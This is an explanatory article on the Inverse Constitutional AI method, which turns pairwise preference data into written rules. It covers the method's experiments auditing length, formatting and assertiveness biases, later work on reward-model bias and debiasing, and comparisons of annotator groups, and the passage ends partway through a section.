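# How Inverse Constitutional AI, co-developed by Timo Kaufmann, finds biases in preference data

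## How the method turns choices into written rules

Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) describes in plain sentences what a set of preference judgements rewards. It takes a dataset in which people or AI models chose the better of two answers, and produces a short list of written rules that a language model can use to reproduce many of those choices. Arduin Findeis of the University of Cambridge led the work, and Timo Kaufmann of LMU Munich was second author. The paper came out in June 2024 and appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

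### Choices without reasons

The input is standard pairwise preference data, in which each record holds a prompt, two answers and the choice of the better one by an annotator, who may be a person or a model. Kostolansky (2024) reproduces one such record in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, an MIT thesis independently given the same name as the method. A user asks how to put ransomware on someone's PC. The preferred answer explains what ransomware is and how to guard against it, while the rejected one suggests taking over the victim's computer. Safety is the obvious reason for the choice, but the preferred answer is also much longer, and nothing in the record shows whether safety or length explains the choice.

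This hardly matters in a single record, but developers collect tens of thousands of records and train models on them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which Kaufmann and three co-authors first posted in December 2023, describes this technique (RLHF) as learning from human feedback instead of an engineered reward function. Developers typically fit a reward model, a network that predicts which answer annotators would prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well on it. If annotators tended to pick long answers, the reward model can learn that preference too. Leaderboards use the same kind of data. Visitors compare two anonymous models and vote, and the votes are combined into a ranking. Because nobody has to define a good answer, the format works for tasks like creative writing, but the ranking also doesn't show what the voters liked.

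A bias in preference data is a pattern in the choices that the data's users would not want a model to learn, so calling something a bias involves a value judgement. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) cite earlier experiments in which annotators sometimes favoured assertive or grammatically correct answers over truthful ones. Most such findings needed specially collected data or concerned traits that a simple program can count, like length. ICAI is an attempt to find biases in existing datasets.

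Four datasets recur in this research. AlpacaEval contains 648 pairs of answers to general instructions, and four people judged each pair. Chatbot Arena (since renamed LMArena) is a website where visitors question two anonymous models and vote on their answers. Its public releases include sets of 33,000 and 55,000 votes. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations, many about values or controversial topics, between 1,396 people of diverse backgrounds and 21 models. In one part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, with roughly 44,000 conversations, annotators picked the more helpful answer. In another, with roughly 42,000, they picked the less harmful one.

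In the Cambridge doctoral thesis *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, Findeis (2026) credits Kaufmann with contributing to the conception, method, software and experiments, all of which Findeis led, and with helping to write the first manuscript. Kaufmann is a doctoral student in the group of Eyke Hüllermeier, a co-author of the paper, and Kaufmann's LMU Munich page lists the research focus as combining reinforcement learning with preference learning. The survey is part of that research and covers how machines learn from people's comparisons, whereas ICAI is meant to help people interpret those comparisons.

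### Constitutional AI, run backwards

Inverse Constitutional AI is named after a training method that Anthropic introduced in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Developers write a list of principles, called the constitution. A model answers prompts, criticises and revises its answers using the principles, and learns from the revisions. Then a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replace human ones in training a reward model. Anthropic's researchers used no human labels for harmlessness. The values the model should learn are written in a document that anyone can read, whereas in ordinary RLHF they are implicit in thousands of choices.

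In Constitutional AI the rules come first and the choices follow from them. ICAI starts with the choices and looks for rules that would have produced them. Findeis and Kaufmann's paper states the problem as

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \{\,\text{agreement}(p_o,\ p_M(c))\ \ \text{s.t.}\ \ |c| \le n\,\}$$

Here *c* is a candidate constitution, *p<sub>o</sub>* denotes the original choices, and *p<sub>M</sub>(c)* denotes the choices that a language model *M* makes on the same pairs when given *c*. Agreement, more clearly called reconstruction accuracy, is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match. The goal is to find the list of at most *n* principles that lets the model reproduce the most choices. Without the limit *n*, one could write a separate rule for every pair, which would explain nothing. Findeis points out that this optimisation problem is a special case of inverse reinforcement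 learning, in which a researcher observes behaviour and infers the reward behind it.

There are too many possible lists of principles written in English to search them all, so the ICAI algorithm scores principles one at a time and combines the best ones, without optimising the list as a whole.

### The five steps

The algorithm is easiest to follow through one example, the principle "Select the response that uses more formal language." It comes from the paper's largest experiment, which drew candidate principles from 1,000 pairs of responses.

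First, a language model is given a single pair, with the annotator's choice marked, and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice. If the annotator preferred a businesslike email to a breezy one, for example, the model might propose a rule about formality, along with several others. By default, the method uses two prompts for each pair. One is neutral. The other states that the selection was meant to find bad samples, and it requires rules that begin "Select the response that" and continue with something bad. The researchers added this second prompt because a single prompt rarely produced rules of both kinds. It also explains why many ICAI principles have disapproving wording, such as "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". That wording is therefore not evidence that an annotator thought in those terms.

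Many pairs produce nearly the same rule. Another pair might yield "sounds more professional". In the second step, a separate model turns every rule into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and a standard algorithm called k-means sorts the rules into *k* clusters. The third step keeps one randomly chosen rule from each cluster. A larger *k* leaves more rules to test, but with too few clusters the method may discard a good rule before testing it.

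The fourth step tests the rules on the data. The model sees pairs without the annotator's choice, together with a batch of rules, and answers A, B or None for each rule, where None means the rule does not apply. But the prompt also includes the line "Vote for all rules, even if you are unsure", which probably makes the model more likely to choose A or B in doubtful cases.

Two measures, relevance and accuracy, summarise the votes. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) defines both formally, using the term coverage for relevance. Relevance is the share of pairs on which the rule gets a vote of A or B. Accuracy is the share of those pairs on which the vote matches the annotator's choice, so coin-flipping would give 50%. For the formality rule on 5,115 Chatbot Arena pairs, Findeis and colleagues report a relevance of 16.0% and an accuracy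 of 53.4%. That is about 818 relevant pairs, of which the rule gets about 437 right and 381 wrong.

In the last step, the algorithm by default drops rules with a relevance below 10% and any that do not help reconstruction, then ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes. With *N* pairs, relevance *r* and accuracy *a*, that difference equals *N* × *r* × (2*a* − 1). On Chatbot Arena, the formality rule would survive with a margin of about 56 votes, but would not rank near the top. On PRISM, its accuracy is higher, at 61.9%, and its margin would be about 96 votes out of 7,490 pairs, but the algorithm would drop it because its relevance is only 5.4%. The ranking therefore tends to favour broad rules that are right slightly more often than not, and the 10% floor removes narrow rules even when they predict well. The top *n* rules (five in most of the experiments) become the constitution.

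To check the constitution, the researchers give it to an AI annotator, a language model that chooses between two answers. They instruct it in its prompt to follow the rules where they apply and to choose at random where they do not. They compare this annotator with a default one, which gets no rules from the dataset and picks the answer it judges better.

The order of the steps matters. Kostolansky, working under Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, finished a thesis on the same problem in May 2024, a month before the Inverse Constitutional AI paper came out. Kostolansky embedded and clustered the preference pairs themselves, then had a model write principles for each cluster from ten examples and tested them on thirty others. The clusters reflected the topics of the conversations rather than the preferences. On HH-RLHF data, the principles had average accuracies between 51.7% and 68.3%, depending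 on the settings, and Kostolansky concluded that the approach had failed to extract a constitution. One remedy the thesis proposes is a "bottom-up" version that writes a principle for each pair first and then clusters the principles, which is the order Findeis and Kaufmann had chosen. Their formulation also measures how well a complete list of rules reproduces the data, which Kostolansky's does not.

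### Tests with known answers

It makes sense to test the method on known preferences before using it to look for unknown biases. The researchers built three synthetic datasets of 30 pairs each. The first encodes tastes on which neither people nor models have strong views (cats or dogs, green or blue, lemon or raspberry ice cream). In the second, the preferred answers are truthful, helpful and polite. The third, which the paper calls "unaligned", reverses every choice in the second. The researchers then wrote rules from 65 AlpacaEval pairs and tested them on 65 others, once with the original majority choices and once with those choices flipped. The table gives the mean reconstruction accuracy over six runs, from Findeis and colleagues.

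| Data | Annotating model | With constitution | Default annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, neutral tastes | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 86.7% | 37.8% |
| Synthetic, ordinary values | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 92.2% | 100% |
| Synthetic, flipped | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 84.4% | 0% |
| AlpacaEval, original | GPT-4o | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | GPT-4o | 66.4% | 26.9% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 39.5% | 35.9% |

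These are 2024 results on models that are now old. The synthetic scores also come from the same pairs that the method used to write the rules, so they show that it can summarise data, but not whether the summary carries over to new pairs. The researchers also fine-tuned a small reward model on these pairs, and it scored 100% on all three sets.

According to the paper, the data favours green over blue, which is a neutral matter of taste. But the best constitution, from a run that got 29 of the 30 pairs right, has two rules in favour of blue and none for green. Ten of the pairs are about colour, so that score is hard to explain unless the data really favoured blue, as the rules state, and the paper's description has the colours reversed.

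Flipped data is the most informative test because language models have already been trained on human preferences much like those in AlpacaEval. An annotator that ignored the constitution entirely would therefore still do well on the original choices, but it would score only about 27% on the flipped ones. GPT-4o's 66.4% on flipped data must therefore come from the text of the rules, and because the test pairs were new, those rules must generalise at least a little. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance even with constitutions written by GPT-4o, which suggests that the weaker model could not follow rules that contradicted its learned preferences. With all 648 pairs, half for writing rules and half for testing, GPT-4o scored 61.5% on flipped data, against 33.8% for the default.

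Simply reversing the default annotator's answers gives 72.3% on flipped AlpacaEval, more than the constitution does. The researchers suspect that a few contrary rules may be enough to put the model into an "opposite persona", in which it picks the worse answer even on pairs that no rule covers. A high score on flipped data is therefore good evidence that the constitution steers the annotator, but weaker evidence that each rule describes its own part of the data. The neutral tastes are a better test of the rules, because reversing the default annotator's answers reached only 62.2% there, against 86.7% with the constitution.

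The researchers also removed parts of the algorithm to see which ones mattered. When they skipped testing and filtering and took rules at random from the clusters, the flipped AlpacaEval score fell from 66.4% to 40.8%, and the neutral-taste score from 86.7% to 51.7%. This suggests that a language model's guesses about why an annotator chose something are of little use until someone counts how often they hold. Using only one neutral generation prompt cut the flipped synthetic score from 84.4% to 62.8% but barely changed the AlpacaEval one. Removing duplicates mattered less, and the flipped AlpacaEval score rose to 70.0% without that step, perhaps because repetition makes a model more likely to follow a rule it would otherwise not follow. The neutral-taste score rose with the number of rules, from 52.2% with one rule to 75.0% with three, 86.7% with five and 90.0% with ten. Most of these averages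 vary by several points or more from run to run, so small gaps between them mean little.

On the original AlpacaEval choices, the constitution did about four points worse than no constitution. Some loss is to be expected, because five short sentences leave out much of what a model has learned about good answers, and the model is instructed to choose at random when none of them applies. Newer models have not made the rules much more complete. When Clifford and colleagues ran ICAI on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM with six models, including GPT-5.4-mini, they got an average of 64.5% on unseen pairs.

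Constitutions can help a reader understand the data whether or not they beat the default annotator, which reproduces 72.6% of the choices without explaining any of them. A constitution gives a possible explanation, although other lists of rules might fit the choices equally well. In three of the six runs on the original AlpacaEval data, the constitution included a rule favouring verbose or redundant answers.

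## Auditing whole datasets for length, list, assertiveness and neutrality biases

A constitution of five rules leaves out most of what the algorithm learns about a dataset, because only broad rules rank high enough to be included. To look for biases, Findeis and colleagues used the scores of individual rules instead. They ran the first four steps of ICAI on 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from the newer Chatbot Arena release, and set the number of clusters to 400 so that narrow rules would be tested too. From the results, they manually selected rules that might describe a bias, mostly ones with high accuracy but also some that rarely applied. They then scored these rules on 13,253 pairs: 7,490 from PRISM, 5,115 from Chatbot Arena and all 648 from AlpacaEval. To save money, they used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, throughout.

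The researchers chose rules partly for doing well on the first 1,000 pairs, so the rules would score misleadingly well on any of those pairs that reappeared in the larger set. The paper calls the two sets a training set and a test set, which implies that they don't overlap, but its description of the procedure doesn't say so. The PRISM figures are consistent with no overlap, since removing 500 of the 8,011 conversations leaves 7,511, just above the 7,490 tested. AlpacaEval contributed no pairs to the first set. If the two Chatbot Arena samples were drawn independently from the 55,000 votes, they would share fewer than 50 pairs. Overlap is therefore unlikely to have changed the results much.

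The paper reports 19 of the hand-picked rules. The table gives five of them in shortened form, with accuracy and then relevance in percent.

| Answer the rule selects | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly lengthy | 57.1 / 97.1 | 57.7 / 96.9 | 52.2 / 80.4 |
| Has a numbered list | 62.3 / 45.5 | 71.6 / 17.7 | 73.4 / 12.2 |
| Takes a definitive stance, without nuance | 57.1 / 11.4 | 49.1 / 31.2 | 58.6 / 10.8 |
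| Too general and vague | 26.8 / 9.6 | 26.1 / 23.1 | 30.4 / 15.7 |
| Puts neutrality ahead of information | 40.8 / 10.2 | 58.0 / 46.2 | 50.0 / 2.2 |

An accuracy far below 50% is as informative as one far above it. When one answer was vaguer than the other, annotators chose the more specific one about 70% of the time on AlpacaEval and 73 to 74% on the other two datasets.

### Length and lists

On Chatbot Arena, the length rule applies to 97.1% of the 5,115 pairs, or about 4,967. It matches the vote on about 2,836 of them and contradicts it on about 2,131, a margin of 705 votes, or 13.8% of all pairs. The list rule matches the vote more often when it applies (62.3%), but it applies to only 45.5% of pairs, so its margin is slightly smaller, at about 573 votes, or 11.2%. On AlpacaEval, the list rule has the larger margin, at 5.7% compared with 3.5% for length.

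GPT-4o-mini seems to have applied the "overly lengthy" rule by simply picking the longer answer each time, since it is hard to believe that 97% of the pairs contain an answer that is too long. The disapproving wording comes from the prompt, which asks for bad traits. Another rule in the audit supports this reading. "Is more concise and structured" applies to 95.5% of Chatbot Arena pairs and has an accuracy of 42.9%, which is exactly 100% minus the 57.1% accuracy of the "overly lengthy" rule. The rule "contains redundant information", which does describe a fault, applies to only 12.8% of the pairs, and in those pairs voters chose the redundant answer just 39.7% of the time. Voters tended to prefer longer answers but not padded ones, so some of what the paper calls verbosity bias may be a reasonable liking for fuller answers.

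Verbosity bias appears in Chatbot Arena and PRISM, even though PRISM's creators had told the models to keep their answers short. The paper's main text describes the bias as consistent across the datasets, but this is doubtful for AlpacaEval. An accuracy of 52.2% there means about 272 matches and 249 mismatches, and coin flips would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

Three of the six AlpacaEval constitutions favoured verbose or redundant answers, but each came from only 65 pairs, and a rule that fits a small sample can fail on the rest of the dataset. In the full audit, the redundancy rule applies to about 47 AlpacaEval pairs and has an accuracy of 44.7%, so it matches roughly 21 choices and contradicts 26. This is too few pairs to show whether the dataset favours redundant answers, though the result leans against it. The constitutions also relied on GPT-4o's votes,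 and GPT-4o may have read "redundant" more loosely, to mean long.

### Assertiveness and neutrality

The definitive-stance rule has its highest accuracy on AlpacaEval, but only about 70 pairs are relevant there, 41 for and 29 against, so the result could easily be luck. On Chatbot Arena, its accuracy is 57.1% over about 583 relevant pairs, which is unlikely to be due to chance. On PRISM, its accuracy is 49.1% over about 2,337 relevant pairs, which means no preference either way.

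Findeis and colleagues also describe this bias as notably common in political contexts, but their own figures don't support this. The rule "lacks neutrality in political matters" has an accuracy of 49.6% on the about 138 Chatbot Arena pairs it applies to and 38.9% on about 734 PRISM pairs, so PRISM annotators mostly chose the more neutral answer.

The researchers caution that language models often hedge and over-qualify, and annotators who chose the assertive answer may have been reacting against that. If so, a developer who trained the preference away could end up with a model that hedges even more. The votes look the same either way, so someone has to read the conversations to find out why annotators preferred the assertive answers.

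The datasets differ most clearly on neutrality. PRISM's annotators chose the answer that put neutrality ahead of information in 58.0% of about 3,460 relevant pairs, while Chatbot Arena's annotators chose it in 40.8% of about 522. AlpacaEval has only about 14 such pairs. The two groups may have different tastes, but they were also having different conversations. PRISM's organisers asked for discussions of values and controversial topics, where people may want a chatbot that declines to take sides, while Chatbot Arena visitors ask about anything.

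The researchers found no direct evidence of gender or minority bias in the constitutions, but they don't treat this as reassuring. Such biases usually affect few pairs and often coincide with another plausible reason for the choice, so detecting them would take more data and more candidate rules per pair.

### A fixed list of traits

Rules that a model generates and a researcher picks by hand differ from one audit to the next, which makes datasets hard to compare. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, used a fixed list of 40 traits instead. They took the traits from earlier research, online discussions of how models differ, and runs of ICAI and a similar method called VibeCheck. The wording is neutral and comparative, such as "is more verbose" or "is more polite". Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash labels which answer in a pair shows more of each trait. A fixed list cannot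 reveal a bias that nobody thought to include, but users of the toolkit can have ICAI generate extra traits.

The toolkit summarises each trait in one number, its strength:

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the accuracy *a* from before, the share of relevant pairs on which the trait vote matches the human choice, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected to match by chance. Cohen's kappa, κ, therefore measures agreement beyond chance. The toolkit shuffles the order of the answers, so *p<sub>e</sub>* is 0.5 and κ becomes 2*a* − 1. Strength runs from −1, where annotators always reject the trait, to 1, where they always choose it.

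This is the margin calculated above for the length rule, except for how it treats ties. On Chatbot Arena, 0.971 × (2 × 0.571 − 1) gives 0.138. Findeis and colleagues report 0.16 for "is more verbose", using a different sample of 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, a different annotating model and different wording. The closeness of the two figures is good evidence that the length result is not due to one particular prompt or model.

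The next table compares four traits across Chatbot Arena, PRISM and MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers.

| Trait (strength) | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| is more polite | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

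All three datasets favor longer answers, and the effect is about twice as strong in MultiPref as in Chatbot Arena. Politeness matters in MultiPref and PRISM but hardly at all in Chatbot Arena, even though one answer was more polite than the other in 42% of its pairs.

Strength measures how much a dataset as a whole rewards a trait, which is useful to someone about to train on it, but it is a poor measure of how much people care about that trait. In the formatting row, PRISM has the lowest strength, even though its annotators liked structure more than Chatbot Arena's voters did. When the two answers differed in structure, PRISM annotators chose the more structured one about 73% of the time, against 62% on Chatbot Arena. PRISM's strength is lower because the answers differed in structure in only 20% of its pairs, compared with 71% on Chatbot Arena.

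For the same reason, a rare trait can have low strength even when the votes on it are lopsided. On Chatbot Arena, one answer was more offensive than the other in only about 1% of pairs. Voters chose the more offensive answer in about 87% of those pairs, but the strength is only 0.01. On MultiPref and PRISM, annotators usually rejected the more offensive answer.

Preferences in PRISM favor the response that "makes more confident statements", with a score of 0.10, but in the earlier audit, the ICAI rule about a definitive stance "without nuance" did no better than chance on the same dataset. The two tests used different annotating models, but they also measured different things. People may like confident answers without liking ones that ignore complications, and the ICAI rule's disapproving wording can conflate the two.

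A figure for a whole dataset also averages over very different tasks. Within Chatbot Arena, verbosity has a strength of 0.20 for songwriting and 0.16 for CVs and cover letters, but −0.03 for professional emails, where voters preferred concise answers. A developer who corrected for length equally across all tasks would make the songwriting responses worse, at least by these voters' standards.

The same measurement can compare models. The toolkit replaces the human choice with a label that always selects one model's answer, so strength shows how far a trait sets that model apart. In April 2025 Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick, while a different, experimental version competed on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues could not access the experimental version, so they used the answers that the Chatbot Arena team had published and gave the same prompts to the public version.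 The experimental version was more verbose (0.97, meaning that it gave the longer answer in at least 97% of the pairs), used more bold and italics (0.96) and sounded more enthusiastic (0.95). Chatbot Arena voters reward length, and bold and italics to a lesser extent (0.08), but enthusiasm hardly at all (0.03). The comparison does not show why Meta made the two versions different.

### From biased data to biased models

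Even a lean of 57 to 43 in the data can matter, because reward models can lean much further than the data they are trained on, as Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They examined 2,500 pairs from a collection used to train several popular reward models. When only one of the two answers was structured, for example as a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, which is close to ICAI's figures for numbered lists. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

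To isolate each trait, they then had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more structured, vaguer, more flattering or fuller of jargon, with as few other changes as possible. On these pairs, the traits had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs. Annotators in the ICAI audit firmly rejected vague answers, so an audit of human choices alone could miss a bias that appears only in the trained model.

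The size of a preference in the data is also a poor predictor of which traits a model will pick up. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) trained models on MultiPref with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the choices without a separate reward model. MultiPref's annotators favoured long answers and answers with Markdown formatting about equally. After training, the smaller of two models' average answer grew by 96 tokens, from 289, but its use of Markdown barely changed.

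### Removing a bias

Findeis and Kaufmann's ICAI paper suggests that developers could remove pairs that fit an unwanted rule, give more weight to pairs that go against it, or edit the constitution and have a model relabel the data. One AlpacaEval constitution included a rule favouring concise answers, so that dataset does contain counterexamples to a length preference. But the researchers tested none of these remedies, and later work by others suggests that each needs care.

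Filtering looks simplest, and the ICAI paper cites earlier work in which it helped, but pairs that fit a bad rule often contain good information too. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers added false preferences for bold text and lists to a dataset of 71,600 pairs. The planted pairs made up 0.7% and 1.4% of the training data. A standard reward model trained on this data chose bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. Filtering the data only partly reduced the bias, and the model did substantially worse on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

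Bharadwaj and colleagues added training data instead. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted trait, had GPT-4o add the trait to the rejected answer, and kept that answer labeled as rejected. Further training on these pairs reduced the reward models' disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with almost no change on RewardBench. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not favored these two traits more than people did, so the correction overshot. It makes sense to check whether a model favors a trait more than people do before correcting for it.

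Developers can also penalise a trait directly during training, but the model may then exploit another one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised length while training a small Llama model. Its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. Similarly, when Ferrara and colleagues applied an existing length correction at its published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens but used more Markdown.

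Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a real fix from a bias that has moved elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. None of the 30 published mitigation works they reviewed reports enough evidence to tell which occurred. They recommend measuring how several traits change in the trained model's own answers, along with correctness. Running ICAI on the cleaned dataset would not be enough for this, but Feedback Forensics can already compare a model's answers before and after training, trait by trait.

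All of these methods assume that someone has decided what counts as bias. BA-DPO makes that assumption explicit. The user declares an attribute, such as length, and the method gives each annotator *k* a bias θ<sub>k</sub> towards it. The probability that this annotator prefers answer *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>2</sub> is

$$\sigma\big(r(y_1) + \theta_k\,\delta(y_1) - r(y_2) - \theta_k\,\delta(y_2)\big)$$

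where *r* is an answer's quality, δ is 1 if the answer has the attribute and 0 if not, and σ turns the difference into a probability. During training, the bias term accounts for part of the annotators' preference, so the model doesn't have to learn it. In tests with artificial biases, where annotators favoured answers signed with certain names, the method removed 81 to 95% of the shift that ordinary DPO produced. On MultiPref it removed about half of the added length. It works only on attributes that the user declares, and an audit like ICAI's could help to draw up that list.

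But if every annotator likes long answers, the votes cannot show how much of that shared preference is bias and how much is a correct judgement that longer answers are better. They show only which annotators like length more than others do, because adding any amount to the quality of all long answers and subtracting the same amount from every θ<sub>k</sub> leaves the predicted votes unchanged. Ferrara and colleagues call separating the two "a normative decision" and recommend involving the people it affects. By default, their method keeps an attribute about as common as it was before preference training, which preserves any bias the model already had.

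## Comparing individuals, groups and kinds of annotator

To compare the preferences of two people or groups, Findeis and colleagues write a separate constitution from each party's choices. An AI annotator then uses each constitution to judge both parties' pairs. If the parties want different things, the annotator should predict a party's choices better than the default annotator does when it uses that party's constitution, and worse when it uses the other's. A rule that nearly everyone follows, such as preferring correct answers, would help on both sets of choices, so it could not produce this pattern.

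### Two Chatbot Arena users

To compare individuals, the researchers picked two anonymous users from the 33,000-vote release of Chatbot Arena because their preferences differed. User A had made 12 choices and User B had made 9. GPT-4o wrote three-rule constitutions for each user, at about $1.10 per run. Because there was so little data, the researchers set no pairs aside for testing, so each constitution's score on its own user comes from the pairs GPT-4o used to write it. The table gives the means over six runs, with the average number of matching choices in parentheses.

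| Choices | User A's constitution | Default annotator | User B's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A (12) | 93.1% (11.2) | 83.3% (10) | 83.3% (10) |
| User B (9) | 79.6% (7.2) | 88.9% (8) | 94.4% (8.5) |

User A's constitution predicted just over one more of A's choices than the default annotator did, and User B's constitution gained half a choice on B's. There was little room for larger gains, because the default annotator had missed only two of A's choices and one of B's. A's constitution did about one choice worse than the default on B's pairs, and B's constitution did exactly as well as the default on A's. Findeis and colleagues conclude that the constitutions "successfully capture individual differences", but a difference of about one choice per user is very weak evidence for that. They also note that the contrast depends on having picked users who differ, and that constitutions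 of similar users may transfer well.

Some of the rules describe a single conversation better than a person. One of User A's constitutions favours the answer that "accurately reflects the historical timeline of The Beatles", and another favours the answer that "provides context about the word 'plagiarism'". This is partly because the researchers replaced the two usual generation prompts for this experiment with one that forbids generic rules and asks for rules tied to the topic of the pair. The usual 10% relevance floor also removes few rules when there are so few choices, since a rule that applies to just one of User B's nine pairs would pass it. User B's rules look more like a lasting taste, because all three of their constitutions printed in the paper (the best, median and worst of the six) begin with a rule against "abrupt or incomplete endings".

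But most of User B's other rules are about stories, while many of User A's are about jokes and facts, so the two users may differ mainly in what they asked for. The task alone can change which answers people prefer, as with the Chatbot Arena voters who rewarded length in songs but not in professional emails. Findeis and colleagues used Feedback Forensics to find similar gaps for other traits. Formal language had a strength of 0.14 for CVs and cover letters but −0.08 for professional emails, and structured formatting had 0.22 for CVs and cover letters but 0.03 for emails. These gaps are among the largest they found, and most traits vary less. Still, someone who mostly requests emails and someone who mostly requests songs could end up with opposite rules about length, even if they agreed on every email and every song.

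The AI annotator's own preferences also affect the scores. Its prompt instructed it to pick at random when no rule applied and not to follow its own opinion. Rules about how stories end should rarely help with jokes and facts, so an annotator that followed this instruction would often have had to guess on User A's pairs. But with User B's constitution, it matched User A's preferences on 10 of the 12 pairs on average, the same as the default annotator. GPT-4o probably used its own judgement, in which case the rules only partly explain the high scores in the table.

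Two constitutions can also differ by chance. Clifford and colleagues found that votes based on constitutions agreed 81% of the time within one model and 73% across models. A fair comparison of two people would therefore need a baseline, such as two constitutions written from different halves of the same person's choices, but nine or twelve choices are too few to split that way.

### Two groups in PRISM

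The PRISM paper had reported that participants born in one region ranked the model Mistral-7b higher than participants did overall, and that those born in another region ranked Llama-2-7b lower, but it gave no concrete explanation. To find one, Findeis and colleagues collected 30 pairs in which the first group (Group A) preferred Mistral-7b's answer to another model's, and 80 pairs in which the second (Group B) preferred another model's answer to Llama-2-7b's. They used the same prompts as for the two Chatbot Arena users and again tested each constitution on the pairs it came from. They do not name the regions.

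| Choices | Group A's constitution | Default annotator | Group B's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (30 pairs) | 77.2% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Group B (80 pairs) | 37.9% | 57.1% | 61.5% |

Group A's constitution matched about 23 of the 30 choices, compared with 17 or 18 for the default annotator. Its worst run did better than the default's best. Group B's constitution matched only three or four more of the 80 choices than the default did, and its worst run scored 55.0%, below the default's average.

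Findeis and colleagues suggest that Group A liked Mistral-7b because it was concise, while Group B wanted more detail. Group A's three printed constitutions are very consistent. They all favour answers that are "concise and to the point" and avoid repetition, and most of their other rules vary the same idea. Group B's rules are more mixed. Its best constitution starts with "more detailed descriptions" but also has a rule about discussing things with an employer, and its median constitution favours an answer that "emphasizes freshness and deliciousness". Each of those last two rules probably comes from a single conversation.

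The 37.9% is more informative than the two higher scores because it comes from testing Group A's constitution on pairs that were not used to write it. It is also well below chance. Reversing every choice the annotator made with Group A's rules would reproduce 62.1% of Group B's choices, slightly more than Group B's own constitution does. So the two sets of pairs really do differ, and the difference seems to be largely about length and directness.

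It is less clear that the contrast is between two groups of people. Mistral-7b wrote the preferred answer in every one of Group A's pairs, and Llama-2-7b wrote the rejected answer in every one of Group B's. A constitution could therefore score 100% on Group A's pairs by recognising Mistral-7b's style. If Mistral-7b tended to give shorter answers than its competitors, a rule about conciseness would fit those pairs regardless of why the group preferred the answers. The selection also leaves out every conversation in which Group A rejected Mistral-7b, and those might have shown the group rejecting concise answers too.

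A control group would help to separate these explanations. One could write a constitution from pairs in which participants born elsewhere preferred Mistral-7b. If it also favoured conciseness, the rule would probably describe the model more than the region. A liking for detail doesn't explain why Group B disliked Llama-2-7b more than the others did, because PRISM's participants as a whole tended to choose longer answers.

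In the doctoral thesis, Findeis proposes using the method to adapt models to different cultures. Developers would collect a few choices from local people, extract a constitution, and have a model use it to label a much larger dataset for training. The rules would have to stay accurate on new conversations, which the PRISM experiment did not test within either group.

### Helpful and harmless choices

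The researchers tested this kind of extension on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which has two parts whose annotators received different instructions. They took 100 choices of the more helpful answer and 100 of the less harmful one, generated a constitution from each set, and tested both constitutions on 1,000 new pairs from each part. They used GPT-4o-mini for every step and repeated the procedure three times. Because the conversations were long, they told the model to focus on the last turn.

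Findeis and colleagues report that each constitution beat the default annotator on new pairs of its own kind, helpful or harmless, but did not transfer well to the other kind. Rules written from a hundred choices therefore improved the labels on a thousand pairs. Every harmless constitution had rules against promoting illegal actions, while the helpful ones often favoured a helpful tone and engagement with the user.

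These aims conflict when a user asks for help with something harmful. If someone asks how to break into a car, a rule that rewards engagement favours the answer with instructions, whereas a rule against promoting crime favours a refusal. Anthropic's researchers had already found that the two objectives conflict, and the ICAI result is consistent with that finding.

The rules probably transfer poorly both because they conflict and because the two parts contain different requests. The harmless part consists of attempts to provoke harmful answers, while the helpful part covers ordinary uses. A rule against promoting crime is little help in choosing between two soup recipes, so an annotator who relied on it would have to guess. Conflicting rules should score below 50%, and irrelevant ones near 50%. A developer who wants a model to be both helpful and harmless needs to know whether the rules conflict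 or are irrelevant, because irrelevant rules can go into one constitution together, but conflicting ones need an order of priority.

### Experts, non-experts and a language model

All of these comparisons use a different set of pairs for each party. MultiPref avoids this problem because several kinds of annotator judged the same answers. Findeis and colleagues analysed 10,000 of its conversations, each with choices from two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo. They measured a fixed list of traits and did not write constitutions. Each column for people in the table combines choices by many annotators, one per conversation, and so does not represent a single individual.

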